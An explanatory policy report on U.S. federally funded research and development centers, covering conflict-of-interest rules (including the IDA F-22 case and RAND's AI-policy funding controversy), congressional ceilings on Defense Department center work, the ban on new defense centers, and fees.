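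The FAR deals with an ordinary contractor's conflicts one contract at a time. The contracting officer looks for significant potential conflicts before the award and must avoid, neutralize or mitigate them. For example, a company that directs the engineering of a weapon system generally may not supply that system. For a lesser conflict, the officer may accept a barrier between two groups of employees, and the agency head can waive the rules. A consulting firm with many conflicting clients can therefore still be eligible for a particular contract.

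An FFRDC must always be free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs, whatever contract it is working on. The provisions on centers in *FAR Overhaul* do not mention mitigation or waivers.

The stricter standard exists because centers have access to sensitive information. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Avoidance of Conflict of Interest* (2007), a memorandum to the sponsors of its centers, explains that a sponsor should not have to hesitate before giving a center military secrets, companies' proprietary data or the government's budget plans. The department therefore wants centers to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

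The FAR's duty applies only to the center, not to the whole organization that runs it. The provision on founding a center requires it to disclose its affairs "as an FFRDC", so a sponsor that wants to know about the operator's other customers or donors must write that into the agreement. The FAR's rules on centers also mention only organizational conflicts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), the instruction that also governs its sponsoring agreements, adds personal conflicts, such as an analyst's shares in a company under study.

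Centers must also follow the ordinary rules when they take on particular jobs. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, bars contractors, FFRDCs and UARCs alike from helping to manage its programs and carrying out research for it at the same time. The policy cites the FAR's section on waivers, so exceptions are presumably possible.

### Separation, data agreements and board seats

A center must at least be a separate unit of its parent, but that unit can share a president, a board and a legal department with the rest of the organization. MITRE's split from Mitretek went further. MITRE argues that nonprofit operators protect centers from shareholders' concerns, and that the separation rule does the same at the few centers that for-profit companies run. But a nonprofit's officers and trustees can still have interests of their own.

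Under the ordinary rules, a contractor that gains access to other companies' proprietary data must sign non-disclosure agreements with them, promising to protect the data and use it only for the intended purpose. This is slow when a center studies a whole industry and needs the cost records of hundreds of firms. Congress therefore authorized a pilot program, due to lapse in December 2020, that made it easier for Defense Department centers to get sensitive data. GAO counted 33 projects enrolled by September 2019, more than half of them at RAND's National Defense Research Institute. Eleven of the 33 had left the program because the researchers discovered that they did not need the data they had requested, which is a reason to check requests even when the center is trustworthy.

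DFARS's *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2026) bars the Defense Department from financing a center if a member of its board also sits on the board of a for-profit company under contract to the department. Congress first imposed this restriction, which is separate from the limits on paying board members, in the appropriations act for fiscal year 1992. It does not apply if the center has a conflict-of-interest policy for its board that the department has approved. In effect, the rule requires a policy and leaves the center to manage its trustees' outside ties under it.

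### Dennis Blair and the F-22 studies

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs three centers, one of which advises the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded U.S. forces in the Pacific, became IDA's president in November 2003. He was also a director of EDO and Tyco, which both supplied parts for the Air Force's F-22 fighter. EDO made the launchers that eject missiles from the aircraft's internal bays, and Tyco made small electronic components.

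IDA completed two studies of the F-22 while Blair was its president. One, delivered in August 2005, estimated the program's costs. The other, delivered in May 2006, compared buying 60 aircraft under a three-year contract with buying them year by year. The law allows a multiyear contract only if it meets six criteria, including substantial savings. Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne told senators that, based on IDA's analysis, the contract would save about $225 million.

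On July 25, 2006, the Washington Post reported Blair's ties to EDO and his statement that he was heavily involved in the multiyear study. He held 31,787 EDO shares and stock options, according to *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*, a post by POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the purchase. Senators John Warner, Carl Levin and John McCain asked for an independent review.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (November 2006) found that Blair had broken IDA's rules but had not affected either study. IDA required employees to disqualify themselves from any work related to their outside business interests. Blair had joined a senior review group for the cost estimate and attended its meetings, which the inspector general considered an actual conflict. On the multiyear study, he had only signed the initial order, received progress reports and read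 the final text. The inspector general concluded that he should still have disqualified himself, because IDA's president can influence any of its studies.

Blair testified that he had considered the question before joining the review group. He reasoned that the cost estimate was only one influence on how many aircraft the government would buy, that the study would not examine EDO's part separately, that IDA's president was responsible for the quality of a study Congress had requested, and that EDO's stake was too small to matter. The inspector general's figures support him on the size of the stake, since EDO's F-22 work was less than half of 1% of the program's cost and its 2005 contract was under 3% of the company's sales. Blair also said he had confused the two studies when he spoke to the Post.

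The evidence that he did not influence the results is fairly strong. Investigators interviewed six IDA analysts who had worked on both studies, and none recalled any substantive guidance from him. The analysts were defending their own work, but their account fits the studies' conclusions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*, IDA researcher Richard Nelson points out that the institute found the Air Force had overestimated the savings from a multiyear contract. A study slanted to help EDO would probably not have found that.

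The case is more worrying for what it shows about the safeguards. Blair had disclosed his seats on both boards every year from 2003 to 2006, as IDA's policy for trustees required. Each year, IDA's general counsel sent a summary of the trustees' disclosures to the chairman of the board and to Blair, as president. Before appointing him, the trustees' search committee had discussed EDO with him and agreed that he would stay out of studies that concerned the company. He then decided, without consulting anyone at IDA, that this rule did not cover the F-22 cost estimate. He applied the rule more strictly in December 2005, when he stepped aside from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs because EDO and a Tyco subsidiary both made it.

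IDA's rules were therefore adequate on paper, and disclosure worked, but nobody then checked the president's judgment about his own interests. The rules told officers without a supervisor to take such questions to a vice president, who ranked below Blair. The federal restriction on shared board members did not help either, because its exception required only that the department approve the institute's conflict policies, and IDA's general counsel testified that it had.

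The inspector general also described a pressure on objectivity that conflict rules do not cover. The Defense Department decided to pursue the three-year contract on December 20, 2005, more than a month before it commissioned IDA's study of whether the contract would save money. The Air Force sent Congress its justification one day after IDA delivered the study, and relied on the study alone to show that the contract met the savings requirement. IDA's analysts may have been independent, but their main customer already wanted a particular answer. The FAR treats closeness to the sponsor as a benefit, and its definition of a conflict concerns a center's other interests.

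Blair left EDO's board at the end of July 2006, gave his shares to a charity and forfeited his options. He resigned from IDA in September. The inspector general made no recommendations and noted that IDA was strengthening its ethics program.

### The 2007 rules and GAO's 2019 study

Eight weeks after the inspector general's report, the under secretary in charge of acquisition sent the department's sponsors the memorandum on avoiding conflicts. The memorandum does not mention Blair. It followed a review of the agreements, contracts and internal policies at all the department's centers, which found that some documents did not meet minimum requirements. Sponsors had until March 15, 2007, to submit revised agreements.

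Several of the new requirements fit the gaps in the Blair case:

- Operators had to screen everyone who could materially influence findings, and the memorandum specifically included chief executives, officers and trustees.
- These people had to file a yearly statement of financial interests, or the center could check for conflicts task by task.
- Operators had to report any conflict to the contracting officer and the sponsor as soon as they identified it, and send a yearly list of conflicts and how they had resolved them.
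- Each operator needed an audit program to test whether people followed the policy, yearly training, and an office responsible for ethics.

Reporting to the sponsor is probably the most important of these, because the person with the conflict no longer makes the decision. But it depends on someone recognizing the conflict, and Blair thought he did not have one.

Other departments were slower to cover the staff of their centers. In 2008 GAO recommended that the Departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services extend their personal conflict-of-interest policies to center employees who could influence research findings or agency decisions. Both departments agreed.

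GAO returned to the subject in its 2019 study. The five centers belonged to three operators: RAND ran three under a single corporate policy, and IDA and the CNA Corporation ran one each. All had corporate policies that included key elements of the department's instruction, and GAO made no recommendations on them. Their methods differed:

| Operator | Screening and training, as representatives described them to GAO |
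|---|---|
| IDA | Automated check at hiring and at the start of each project. It may waive an interest of less than $15,000 in a single company. Its policy requires yearly conflict-of-interest training. |
| RAND | Automated check at hiring and for each new project, because staff do not know in advance what they will work on. The system flags anyone who has not filed a statement within a year. |
| CNA | Staff who skip the required training lose access to the timecard system and receive no pay until they complete it. |

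The conflicts of interest that the centers gave as examples were small and easy to fix. RAND had an employee sell stock inherited during a project, and took another off a project related to a spouse's commercial work. CNA reassigned an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy.

GAO's report is good evidence that the policies exist and that staff use them, but weaker evidence that the policies catch serious conflicts. GAO reported what the centers told it and did not describe an independent search for conflicts the centers had missed. Its examples also all involve personal conflicts of interest. Officials told GAO that the primary sponsor has some control over a center's business affairs, which can limit the risk of organizational conflicts. The sponsor has less control when more of the operator's business is outside the center.

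Congress had asked for a broader examination in Section 895 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, which ordered the review of technical advisers' competitive advantages. The review was to cover how well the department's conflict policies worked, how it used non-disclosure agreements and whether it applied the right regulations. According to Gallo, the section also told the department to issue guidance "if necessary" on identifying, mitigating and preventing such advantages. Gallo mentions no guidance that resulted. GAO's finding that the study centers had suitable policies covers only part of what Congress asked about, because it leaves out the engineering centers, which are more deeply involved in choosing and buying weapons.

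### RAND's private funding and AI policy

RAND also takes grants from foundations and other private donors, and in 2023 those grants raised a conflict-of-interest question that the rules for centers barely address. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape President Joe Biden's October executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico noted that the reporting requirements closely matched the foundation's priorities. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, an AI developer.

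In the same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an AI safety institute. They questioned how it was choosing outside groups for research funding. Press reports identified RAND as an expected recipient.

RAND responded that the government had sought its help. In a recording that Politico obtained, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told staff that national security agencies that were worried about catastrophic risks from AI had asked for its analyses. RAND also maintains that its funders do not control its findings. Open Philanthropy had published its grants.

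The dispute in this case was about objectivity. Biased ground rules and unequal access to information fit poorly because the foundation was not bidding for federal work. Critics reasonably complained that officials might take RAND's advice as disinterested when a donor with strong views on the subject was paying for related research. Moskovitz's investment is weaker evidence of a conflict because the reporting duty also applied to Anthropic, although such rules can favor large developers that can afford to comply. A donor may also choose a research group because they already agree, in which case the money lets the group produce more advice without changing its content. No public investigation like the one into Blair seems to have tested these explanations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

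The rules left RAND's sponsors with little to enforce because the FAR's duties apply to RAND's centers and the criticism concerned RAND as a whole. The Defense Department's 2007 definition is wider because it includes indirect financial relationships related to the work under a contract. A grant to RAND for AI research could fall within it if one of RAND's defense centers advised the department on AI. The sponsor would still have to decide, without guidance from the memorandum, whether a donor's policy views count as a conflicting interest.

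Matheny also had an outside tie that resembled Blair's more closely. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. He stepped down in December 2023, and Anthropic said this was to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's future policy work.

### The 2022 law and the FAR rewrite

In December 2022, Congress ordered clearer rules for all contractors by passing the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, after House investigators reported that the consulting firm McKinsey had advised the Food and Drug Administration while working for opioid makers. The law gave the FAR Council 18 months to define the three kinds of conflict, give examples of risky relationships with public, private and foreign entities, and write standard clauses that require contractors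 to disclose relevant information. These duties apply to the contractor, which at a center is normally the parent organization, so they could cover outside relationships that the FFRDC provisions do not.

The council missed its June 2024 deadline. In January 2025 it proposed a rule that would move the subject from Part 9 of the FAR to Part 3, which covers improper business practices. But the FAR rewrite began three months later, and its model text kept the conflict rules in Part 9, with light edits and the old examples. The proposed rule was still pending in April 2026. Agencies have therefore been applying much the same conflict rules as before the law, and the centers' conflict duties have not changed.

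The law could matter more if the FAR's proposed four-year expiration clause takes effect. Conflict rules for ordinary contractors would survive because Congress has ordered them, but the stricter duty that applies to centers could lapse along with the competition ban. The Defense Department's instruction would still impose that duty on the department's ten centers, while other sponsors would have to rely on their agreements or policies.

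## Congressional ceilings on staff years at Defense Department centers

Conflict-of-interest rules and the competition ban restrict the kinds of work that centers and their operators may take on. In the Defense Department's annual appropriations act, Congress also limits how much technical work the department may buy from its ten centers. Congress used to set this limit in staff years of technical effort, each roughly equal to one technical employee's work for a year, but now sets it in dollars.

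### The limit for fiscal year 2026

The latest limit is in Section 8026 of the defense part of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*, Public Law 119-75. Under the text the House sent to the Senate in January 2026, the department may spend at most $2,886,300,000 on the centers' "professional technical staff-related costs". Study and analysis centers may receive at most $461,300,000 of that. The section gives no number of staff years and does not define staff-related costs.

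However, the same section requires the secretary of defense to report, with the fiscal year 2027 budget request, how many staff years the department plans to give each center, program by program, and what they will cost. Other parts of the section restrict centers' fees and the pay of their board members.

The limit does not apply to staff years paid for by the National Intelligence Program, which funds national intelligence work across the government, or the Military Intelligence Program, which funds the armed forces' own intelligence activities. Congress sets any limit on these staff years separately, according to the Department of Defense's instruction on its centers. A sponsor that has used up its ordinary staff years cannot use staff years from the intelligence programs instead because, as GAO explained in its 2019 study, the department may not spend those programs' money on other defense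 work.

The department also leaves capital equipment, such as antennas and radar systems, out of the figures it reports under the ceiling. Officials told GAO that equipment costs would obscure how much labor the department was buying. In fiscal year 2018 the department committed about $3.2 billion to its centers, of which about $2.2 billion was for work under the ceiling. Intelligence work and equipment accounted for most or all of the rest. Excluding equipment would matter more at an AI developer, which spends heavily on computers.

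The limit also excludes work for other agencies, as the Defense Business Board pointed out in 2016. The 2026 provision covers only "the funds appropriated in this Act". The Department of Homeland Security's budget is in the same consolidated law, but Congress specified that "this Act" means only the division in which the words appear. A study that Homeland Security pays a defense center to do therefore does not count toward the limit.

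A literal reader could also argue that money left over from earlier defense acts does not count. Section 8026's rule on what centers may do with fees covers funds available "from any source during the current fiscal year", so Congress could have written a broader rule here too. The department may still apply the limit to all its spending in a given year.

The 2026 limit covered the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, and Congress must set a new one in each year's act. If Congress doesn't pass a full-year act in time, it usually passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding and conditions, which would normally include this limit.

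### What counts as a staff year

The Defense Department defines a staff year as nominally 1,810 hours of paid technical work. A person who worked 40 hours a week all year would work 2,080 hours, so the definition leaves nearly seven weeks for holidays and other time away from technical work. Federal agencies usually measure their own workforces in full-time equivalents, which, unlike staff years, include every kind of work and vary with the number of paid hours in that year.

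The ceiling therefore differs from a limit on headcount. An accountant at the Aerospace Corporation uses no staff years, and two engineers who each spend half their time on defense projects use one between them. Officials told GAO that the spending they report under the ceiling includes overhead, so the accountant's salary can still affect the cost of a staff year.

### How a program office gets hours

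The department's instruction, last amended in 2019, describes the procedure for a limit in staff years. It has these steps:

1. *Forecast.* Each primary sponsor estimates how many staff years its center will need in the coming budget year. The under secretary for research and engineering combines the estimates and sends them to Congress.
2. *Limit.* Congress sets the total and the smaller limit for study and analysis centers.
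3. *Division.* An official in the under secretary's office divides the total among the primary sponsors and attaches a dollar limit to each share.
4. *Request.* An office that wants work done describes the project, explains why a center should do it, checks that the estimated hours are reasonable and identifies the money to pay for it.
5. *Approval.* The primary sponsor checks that the project fits the center's mission and that the center's share can cover it. The project then goes onto the center's contract.
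6. *Report.* At the end of the year, each sponsor tells the under secretary's office how many staff years it funded and how much money it committed. The department sends these totals to Congress.

Suppose an Army office wants the Software Engineering Institute to test the software in a new radio. The job needs four engineers for six months, or two staff years. The office can pay for the work from its own budget, but the staff years come out of the share that the institute's primary sponsor controls. If that share is used up, the office cannot buy the work.

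The primary sponsor then has to choose between projects. Sponsors told GAO for its 2022 report that they rank requests by fit with their own mission and the department's strategy. The instruction also tells them to shift existing work over time to make room for urgent new needs. A sponsor could presumably ask the under secretary's office for a larger share, but the extra hours would have to come from another center. Nobody in the department can raise the total, because the instruction allows exceptions only to limits not set by statute.

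The 2026 act probably makes dollars the starting point for the division among sponsors. The department already attached a dollar limit to each sponsor's share, so the administrative change may be small. The change in who controls the money matters more, because the department could revise its own dollar limits but cannot revise one that Congress sets.

From fiscal year 2013 to 2018, the two systems engineering centers, run by Aerospace and MITRE, received about 55% of the money for capped work. The three laboratories received 27% and the five study centers 18%. Funding also varied among the study centers. The Institute for Defense Analyses averaged about $134 million a year for its center, and RAND's Arroyo Center about $39 million.

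### What the ceiling is worth in dollars

GAO lists the Software Engineering Institute's staff years beside the money that the Defense Department committed to it. The last column divides the money by the staff years to estimate the cost of a staff year.

| Fiscal year | Defense projects | Staff years | Defense money | Cost per staff year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 222 | 199 | $76.3 million | $383,000 |
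| 2020 | 218 | 206 | $83.7 million | $406,000 |
| 2021 | 195 | 203 | $83.7 million | $412,000 |

At the 2021 rate, the Army office's two staff years would cost about $825,000, or $228 an hour. The rate is much higher than the engineers' pay because it also covers benefits, support staff, buildings and other overhead.

The ceiling for fiscal year 2021 was 6,053 staff years, or about 11 million hours. If every center had cost as much per staff year as the institute, using the full ceiling would have cost about $2.5 billion, close to the roughly $2.6 billion the department reported committing to its centers that year.

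At the institute's 2021 rate, the 2026 limit of $2,886.3 million would pay for about 7,000 staff years, but costs have almost certainly risen since then. If Congress meant to keep the ceiling near 6,053 staff years, the new limit allows about $477,000 for each, 16% more than the institute's 2021 rate. That is about 3% a year, which is plausible for a technical workforce. The dollar limit may therefore be the old ceiling converted into money, although one center's costs are weak evidence for all ten.

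The limit for study centers fits this explanation. Dividing $461.3 million by their 2021 ceiling of 1,148 staff years gives about $402,000 per staff year, while the remaining money and staff years give about $494,000 for the other centers. In fiscal year 2018, a staff year cost about $338,000 at the study centers and $371,000 elsewhere, if the department used its whole ceiling.

A dollar limit gives Congress firmer control of spending than a staff-year ceiling does, but less control over the number of hours. Under a ceiling of 6,053 staff years, a center that raised salaries could still do the same amount of work if its sponsors found the money. Under a fixed dollar limit, a 5% rise in the cost of a staff year would cut that total by about 290 staff years, more than the Software Engineering Institute's whole total for 2021. Sponsors now have a stronger reason to question a center's overhead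 and pay, and centers have a reason to give more work to junior staff.

### Where the ceiling came from

Congress introduced the ceiling in the 1990s. According to a 2008 GAO report, lawmakers were concerned that the Defense Department was using its centers inefficiently. The ceiling was meant to ensure that the centers did appropriate work and that the department used its limited resources on its highest priorities.

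Defense Department funding for its centers rose about 23% between fiscal years 1985 and 1990, according to GAO's 1996 report, and was then cut over the next five years. Study centers were cut less heavily than systems engineering centers, which may help explain why Congress gave study centers a separate limit, though GAO does not connect the two.

The levels below come from the 2026 act and from GAO's 2019 and 2022 reports.

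| Fiscal year | Limit for all ten centers | Limit for study and analysis centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 5,750 staff years | 1,125 staff years |
| 2018 | 6,030 staff years | 1,125 staff years |
| 2021 | 6,053 staff years | 1,148 staff years |
| 2026 | $2,886.3 million | $461.3 million |

Congress switched from limiting staff years to limiting dollars sometime after fiscal year 2021. Until then, the ceiling had changed little. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*, a web page that still lists the 2021 figures as current, puts the historical total at around 6,000 staff years. Congress added 280 staff years in 2018, all for laboratories and systems engineering centers. By 2021 it had added another 23, and the study centers' limit had risen by the same number.

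Neither GAO nor the department explains why the ceiling should be about 6,000 staff years. A ceiling based on how much work only the centers could do would probably have varied more as the department's programs changed. The actual ceiling's stability suggests that Congress mostly wanted to stop the centers from growing.

Under the old ceiling, the study centers' limit stayed at 1,125 staff years from fiscal year 2013 through 2018, but the department's spending on their capped work still rose from about $320 million to $380 million, an increase of roughly 9% after inflation. Sponsors may have used more of the permitted hours, or each hour may have become more expensive. GAO does not give the number of staff years used, which would settle the question.

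### Demand, delay and work outside the limit

GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2018), a report mainly about the military's own laboratories, contains the clearest complaints about the ceiling. Officials at the Software Engineering Institute said they turned down many defense programs' requests because of it. The Pentagon office that managed the centers said demand was "significantly greater" than the limit, and that the limit significantly constrained the department's use of them. Officials said that when the hours ran out, the department had to defer work to later years because it had no other legal way to get it done.

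The department's own page also describes sponsors' yearly requests as far above the ceiling, so the shortage seems real. But requests are a poor measure of need, since many offices would ask for a center's help even if a company could do the job, because they can avoid competitive bidding. The people who described the problem to GAO ran a center or managed the program, so they had an interest in a higher ceiling. GAO made no recommendation on the issue.

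It is also hard to accept the claim that the department had no legal alternative for any of the deferred work. In most of the justifications that GAO read for its 2022 report, sponsors conceded that other sources could do some of the work, and a sponsor short of hours could in principle have opened that work to competition. The claim is more convincing for projects that involve rival companies' confidential data.

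Delay can also undermine the quick response that sponsors cite as a reason for using centers. If an urgent question arises in August and the center has no hours left, the sponsor has to postpone other projects or wait for the new fiscal year. Keeping some hours in reserve would help, but the sponsor would have to turn away more work earlier in the year.

Congress intended the ceiling to direct the centers to the department's highest priorities, but whether it does depends on how well the department divides the staff years. The available evidence is not encouraging, because each study center's share of the money stayed fairly constant from fiscal year 2013 to 2018, and the Software Engineering Institute's staff years barely changed from 2019 to 2021. Military needs may have been just as stable, or officials may have started each year from the previous year's division. The under secretary's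 office was poorly placed to tell which, because some sponsors had resisted its requests for data on spending by project.

The ceiling also limits how much work a center does without restricting it to work the center should be doing. A center could use all its hours on tasks that companies could do equally well and still comply. Sponsors are supposed to prevent this when they approve each project. The ceiling gives them a reason to be selective, since hours spent on routine work cannot be used elsewhere.

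Some of the centers' growth can fall outside the limit. Spending on intelligence work and equipment at the ten centers rose from about $0.8 billion in fiscal year 2013 to about $1.0 billion in 2018. It grew somewhat faster than spending on capped work, though the figures are too rounded to give an exact rate. According to NCSES, the ten centers' total federal R&D spending was about $4.8 billion in fiscal year 2024, so the 2026 limit of $2.9 billion probably covers about three-fifths of it. The department's instruction sets no numerical limit on a center's work for other agencies, as long as it doesn't hurt the center's work for the department.

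The 2017 figures do not show excess defense work moving to the UARCs, which would be the most obvious place for it to go. UARCs also receive work without competition, and GAO lists the congressional ceiling as a feature of FFRDCs but not of UARCs. The average UARC received $27 million from the department in 2017, 15% less than in 2016, although the FFRDCs' ceiling had been the same for five years.

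Later figures are ambiguous. According to Gallo, the department had 13 UARCs in 2018 and has 15 now, while the number of its FFRDCs has stayed at ten. Federal agencies committed $2.18 billion to UARCs in fiscal year 2024, far more than 13 centers at $27 million each, but that total includes money from agencies outside the department and comes from a different survey. The department may have added UARCs to gain expertise in particular subjects rather than because of the ceiling.

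There is even less evidence about ordinary contractors. GAO did not track what happened after the Software Engineering Institute turned down requests, so its report does not show how many of the offices that made them hired a company, waited a year or abandoned the project. A record of these outcomes would help Congress judge whether the ceiling moves work to companies that do it well, as its supporters want, or mostly delays it, which would strengthen the case for raising the ceiling.

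### The ban on new defense centers

Section 8026 also bars the use of the act's money to establish a new Defense Department center. The ceiling covers all defense centers together, so a new one would not add staff years by itself, but it would create another organization with staff to support and a sponsor asking for a larger total.

Congress closed two possible loopholes in the same sentence. An organization that already runs a center may not use the money to set up another as a separate entity, so RAND could not add a fourth defense center to its three. Existing centers and other nonprofits also may not use the money to form a joint membership corporation that would become a center.

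The two youngest of the department's ten centers, the Software Engineering Institute and RAND's National Defense Research Institute, date from 1984, according to the list in GAO's 2022 report. Civil agencies have kept creating centers, and all four that MITRE has added since its 1996 split serve those agencies. The ban doesn't explain the whole difference, because the department already had centers for most of its needs. But it does protect the seven organizations that run the department's centers, because a newcomer can enter only by taking over an existing one.

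A separate, permanent law, Section 4126 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, would apply if Congress lifted the ban. It was Section 2367 when the department wrote its instruction. In 1990, the FAR adopted the law's requirement of a report to Congress and a 60-day wait for centers that did not exist before June 2, 1986. All ten current centers existed before that date, so they are exempt.

Section 4126 gives Congress notice and time to object, but the department can go ahead after 60 days if Congress does nothing. Under the yearly ban, the department cannot go ahead unless Congress writes an exception or leaves the ban out of the next appropriations act. The ban expires if Congress does not renew it, whereas Section 4126 remains in force without renewal.

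The ban covers money to establish a Defense Department center, while Section 4126, as the department's instruction describes it, covers money to operate any center founded after the 1986 date. If the Energy Department founded a new center and the Defense Department agreed to pay part of its running costs, the ban might not apply, but the report and the waiting period apparently would. Paying for a single project at such a center probably does not count as paying to operate it.

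The Defense Department can also give new work to an existing center by revising its core statement after a comprehensive review. Section 4126 exempts applied scientific research under laboratory conditions from its rule that a center's work must fit the sponsoring agreement, so Lincoln Laboratory has more room than a study center to move into a new field. But a large new program would have to fit under the same ceiling. In fiscal year 2021, a program that needed 500 staff years would have taken about 8% of the total from the centers' other work unless Congress had raised the limit.

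## Fees, spending and executive pay

The section of the 2026 appropriations act that caps Defense Department spending on its centers also restricts how the centers may use their fees. Fees, which sponsors pay on top of reimbursed costs, came to only about 4% of contract costs at the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE in the early 1990s. Congress and its auditors have still examined them repeatedly since the 1960s, because operators can spend them on things the government refuses to pay for directly.

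### Why a nonprofit gets a fee

MITRE and Aerospace have no shareholders, and the government reimburses their allowable costs. The usual justification for also paying them a fee is that reimbursement arrives late and doesn't cover every cost.

In fiscal year 1994, the Army put no money on MITRE's contract until November 30, 1993, two months after work began, and by January it had provided only 16% of the year's estimated cost. MITRE could not bill for work until the money was on the contract, so it borrowed. At the end of January it had $85.6 million in unbilled costs for all its customers, about 73% of its net worth, and $47.6 million in loans. Interest cost it $866,000 that fiscal year. The government does not reimburse interest under its procurement rules, so MITRE needed fees to cover it.

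The military services caused much of this problem themselves. GAO's November 1995 report on MITRE's fee, *Federally Funded R&D Centers*, estimated that prompt funding by the Army and Air Force would have cut MITRE's average unbilled costs by $23.1 million, more than its average borrowing of $21.7 million. Several program managers said they had held money back for contingencies, and one did not know that the delays hurt MITRE. The Air Force already advanced money to Aerospace from a revolving account, so a fee was not the only remedy.

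Equipment creates a similar gap. An operator has to pay for a laboratory instrument or a computer at once, but the government reimburses the cost gradually, as the equipment loses value.

The government never reimburses some other costs, including interest, most charitable gifts, first-class airfare and meals for employees' spouses. An operator can hardly avoid some of these but could easily do without others, and most of the disputes have been about which costs belong in which group.

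Fees also paid for independent research, meaning projects that the center chooses for itself. David Bell's group supported this in 1962 because it thought nonprofits needed such research to attract and keep staff. Aerospace later credited its program with extending the life expectancy of sensors on military weather satellites by 50%. It preferred to pay for the research from its fee because Air Force program managers, who had more immediate goals, might not agree to fund it. The argument against using fees is that the government can reimburse research like any other cost, which puts it under routine audit. The Army and Air Force began reimbursing MITRE's research this way in fiscal year 1995, so research no longer justified a fee there.

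### How a sponsor sets the fee

In the mid-1990s, defense regulations told contracting officers to look first at an operator's retained earnings. Retained earnings are not necessarily cash, because the operator may have spent them on equipment or be waiting for customers to pay. If the operator still needed a fee, the officer estimated how much it needed for equipment, working capital and unreimbursed expenses, then subtracted its other sources of money.

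Suppose an operator expects to need $10 million next year: $6 million for equipment, $3 million for working capital and $1 million for expenses that the government will not reimburse. It expects $5 million in depreciation payments on older equipment and $1 million in interest and fees from other customers, which leaves a gap of $4 million. If it also has $1.5 million in retained earnings that it can spend, the sponsor should offer a fee of $2.5 million, or 1.25% of a $200 million contract.

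Real accounts have the same structure. The table shows Aerospace's sources and uses of funds in fiscal year 1993, from GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (September 1995), a report on the company's fee.

| Source | Amount | Use | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force fee | $15.5 million | Independent research | $11.5 million |
| Depreciation and amortization payments | $14.5 million | Capital equipment | $14.3 million |
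| Interest, other fees and change in working capital | $1.5 million | Improvements to property | $3.8 million |
| | | Unreimbursed expenses | $1.9 million |
| Total | $31.5 million | Total | $31.5 million |

Aerospace pooled these funds in its accounts, so nobody could link an expense to a particular source. Its contract did not say how it should use the fee. Air Force officials relied on Aerospace to follow the plan it had presented, and they could negotiate a lower fee the next year if it did not.

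This method gives an operator little reason to economize, because its savings become retained earnings, which the sponsor can use to justify a smaller fee. The method also depends on good forecasts. In three of the four years from 1991 to 1994, MITRE underestimated the fees it would earn from customers outside the Defense Department. In 1994 it underestimated them by about $1.2 million, so it collected more than the Army and Air Force had expected when they set the fees they would pay.

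The Air Force and the Army calculated fees differently. When MITRE planned a new loan for 1995, the Air Force counted the loan as a source of cash, with an allowance for repayments, and awarded a fee of 0.9% of estimated costs. The Army ignored the loan and awarded 2.3%.

Fees can also reward good work, which conflicts with basing them on need. The Air Force began basing Aerospace's fee on performance in fiscal year 1995, but in May 1995 a Defense Department review recommended basing fees on need at all the department's centers. The Energy Department started adding performance measures to its laboratory contracts in 1994, but GAO found in December 1995 that not all of them linked the fee to performance.

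### Aerospace and the 1965 House inquiry

In June 1961, about a year after Aerospace was founded, the House Appropriations Committee complained that contracting with nonprofits was to a considerable extent "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". It called Aerospace's salaries excessive and its overhead too high, cut its funding and imposed a ceiling that could rise only with the committee's consent. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), a technical advisory office of Congress, recounts the episode in *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* and points out that paying more than the civil service was part of the reason for having the centers.

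A House Armed Services subcommittee led by Porter Hardy, a Virginia Democrat, examined the company more closely in 1964 and 1965. It looked at Aerospace's fee, salaries, property purchases, construction, moving costs and sick leave, but did not try to evaluate the company's technical work. The Air Force strongly supported Aerospace throughout. The subcommittee held four days of hearings in May 1965 and published its findings that August in *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control*.

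On the fee, the subcommittee observed that some of Aerospace's independent research would normally be reimbursable, and concluded that the government could reimburse all of it. The Defense Department recommended the same change 30 years later. In 1995 Aerospace still objected that the change would weaken its managers' and trustees' authority over the research and add paperwork.

The inquiry led more immediately to a law requiring Aerospace to get congressional authorization before buying buildings or land, even if it paid from its fee. Aerospace had already built several facilities, so the law had little effect until the 1970s, when a new building took two years to get approval.

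### Missing guidance and the 1992 Senate report

The Hardy inquiry dealt with one company, and sponsors still had no common standard for what a fee should cover. In 1969 GAO recommended guidelines with examples of costs that contracting officers could consider. It repeated the recommendation in 1982 and suggested that the White House procurement office include fees in its draft policy on centers. The policy letter, issued in 1984, told sponsors to identify the conditions that would affect fee negotiations but did not list acceptable costs. Defense rules allowed fees to cover unreimbursed expenses that were "ordinary and necessary" but did not define either word.

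In July 1992 a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published its own investigation of the centers, *Inadequate federal oversight of federally funded research and development centers* (1992). One of the subcommittee's concerns was whether agencies had adequately justified the fees they paid on top of costs. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, later asked GAO to examine MITRE's fee, which led to GAO's November 1995 report.

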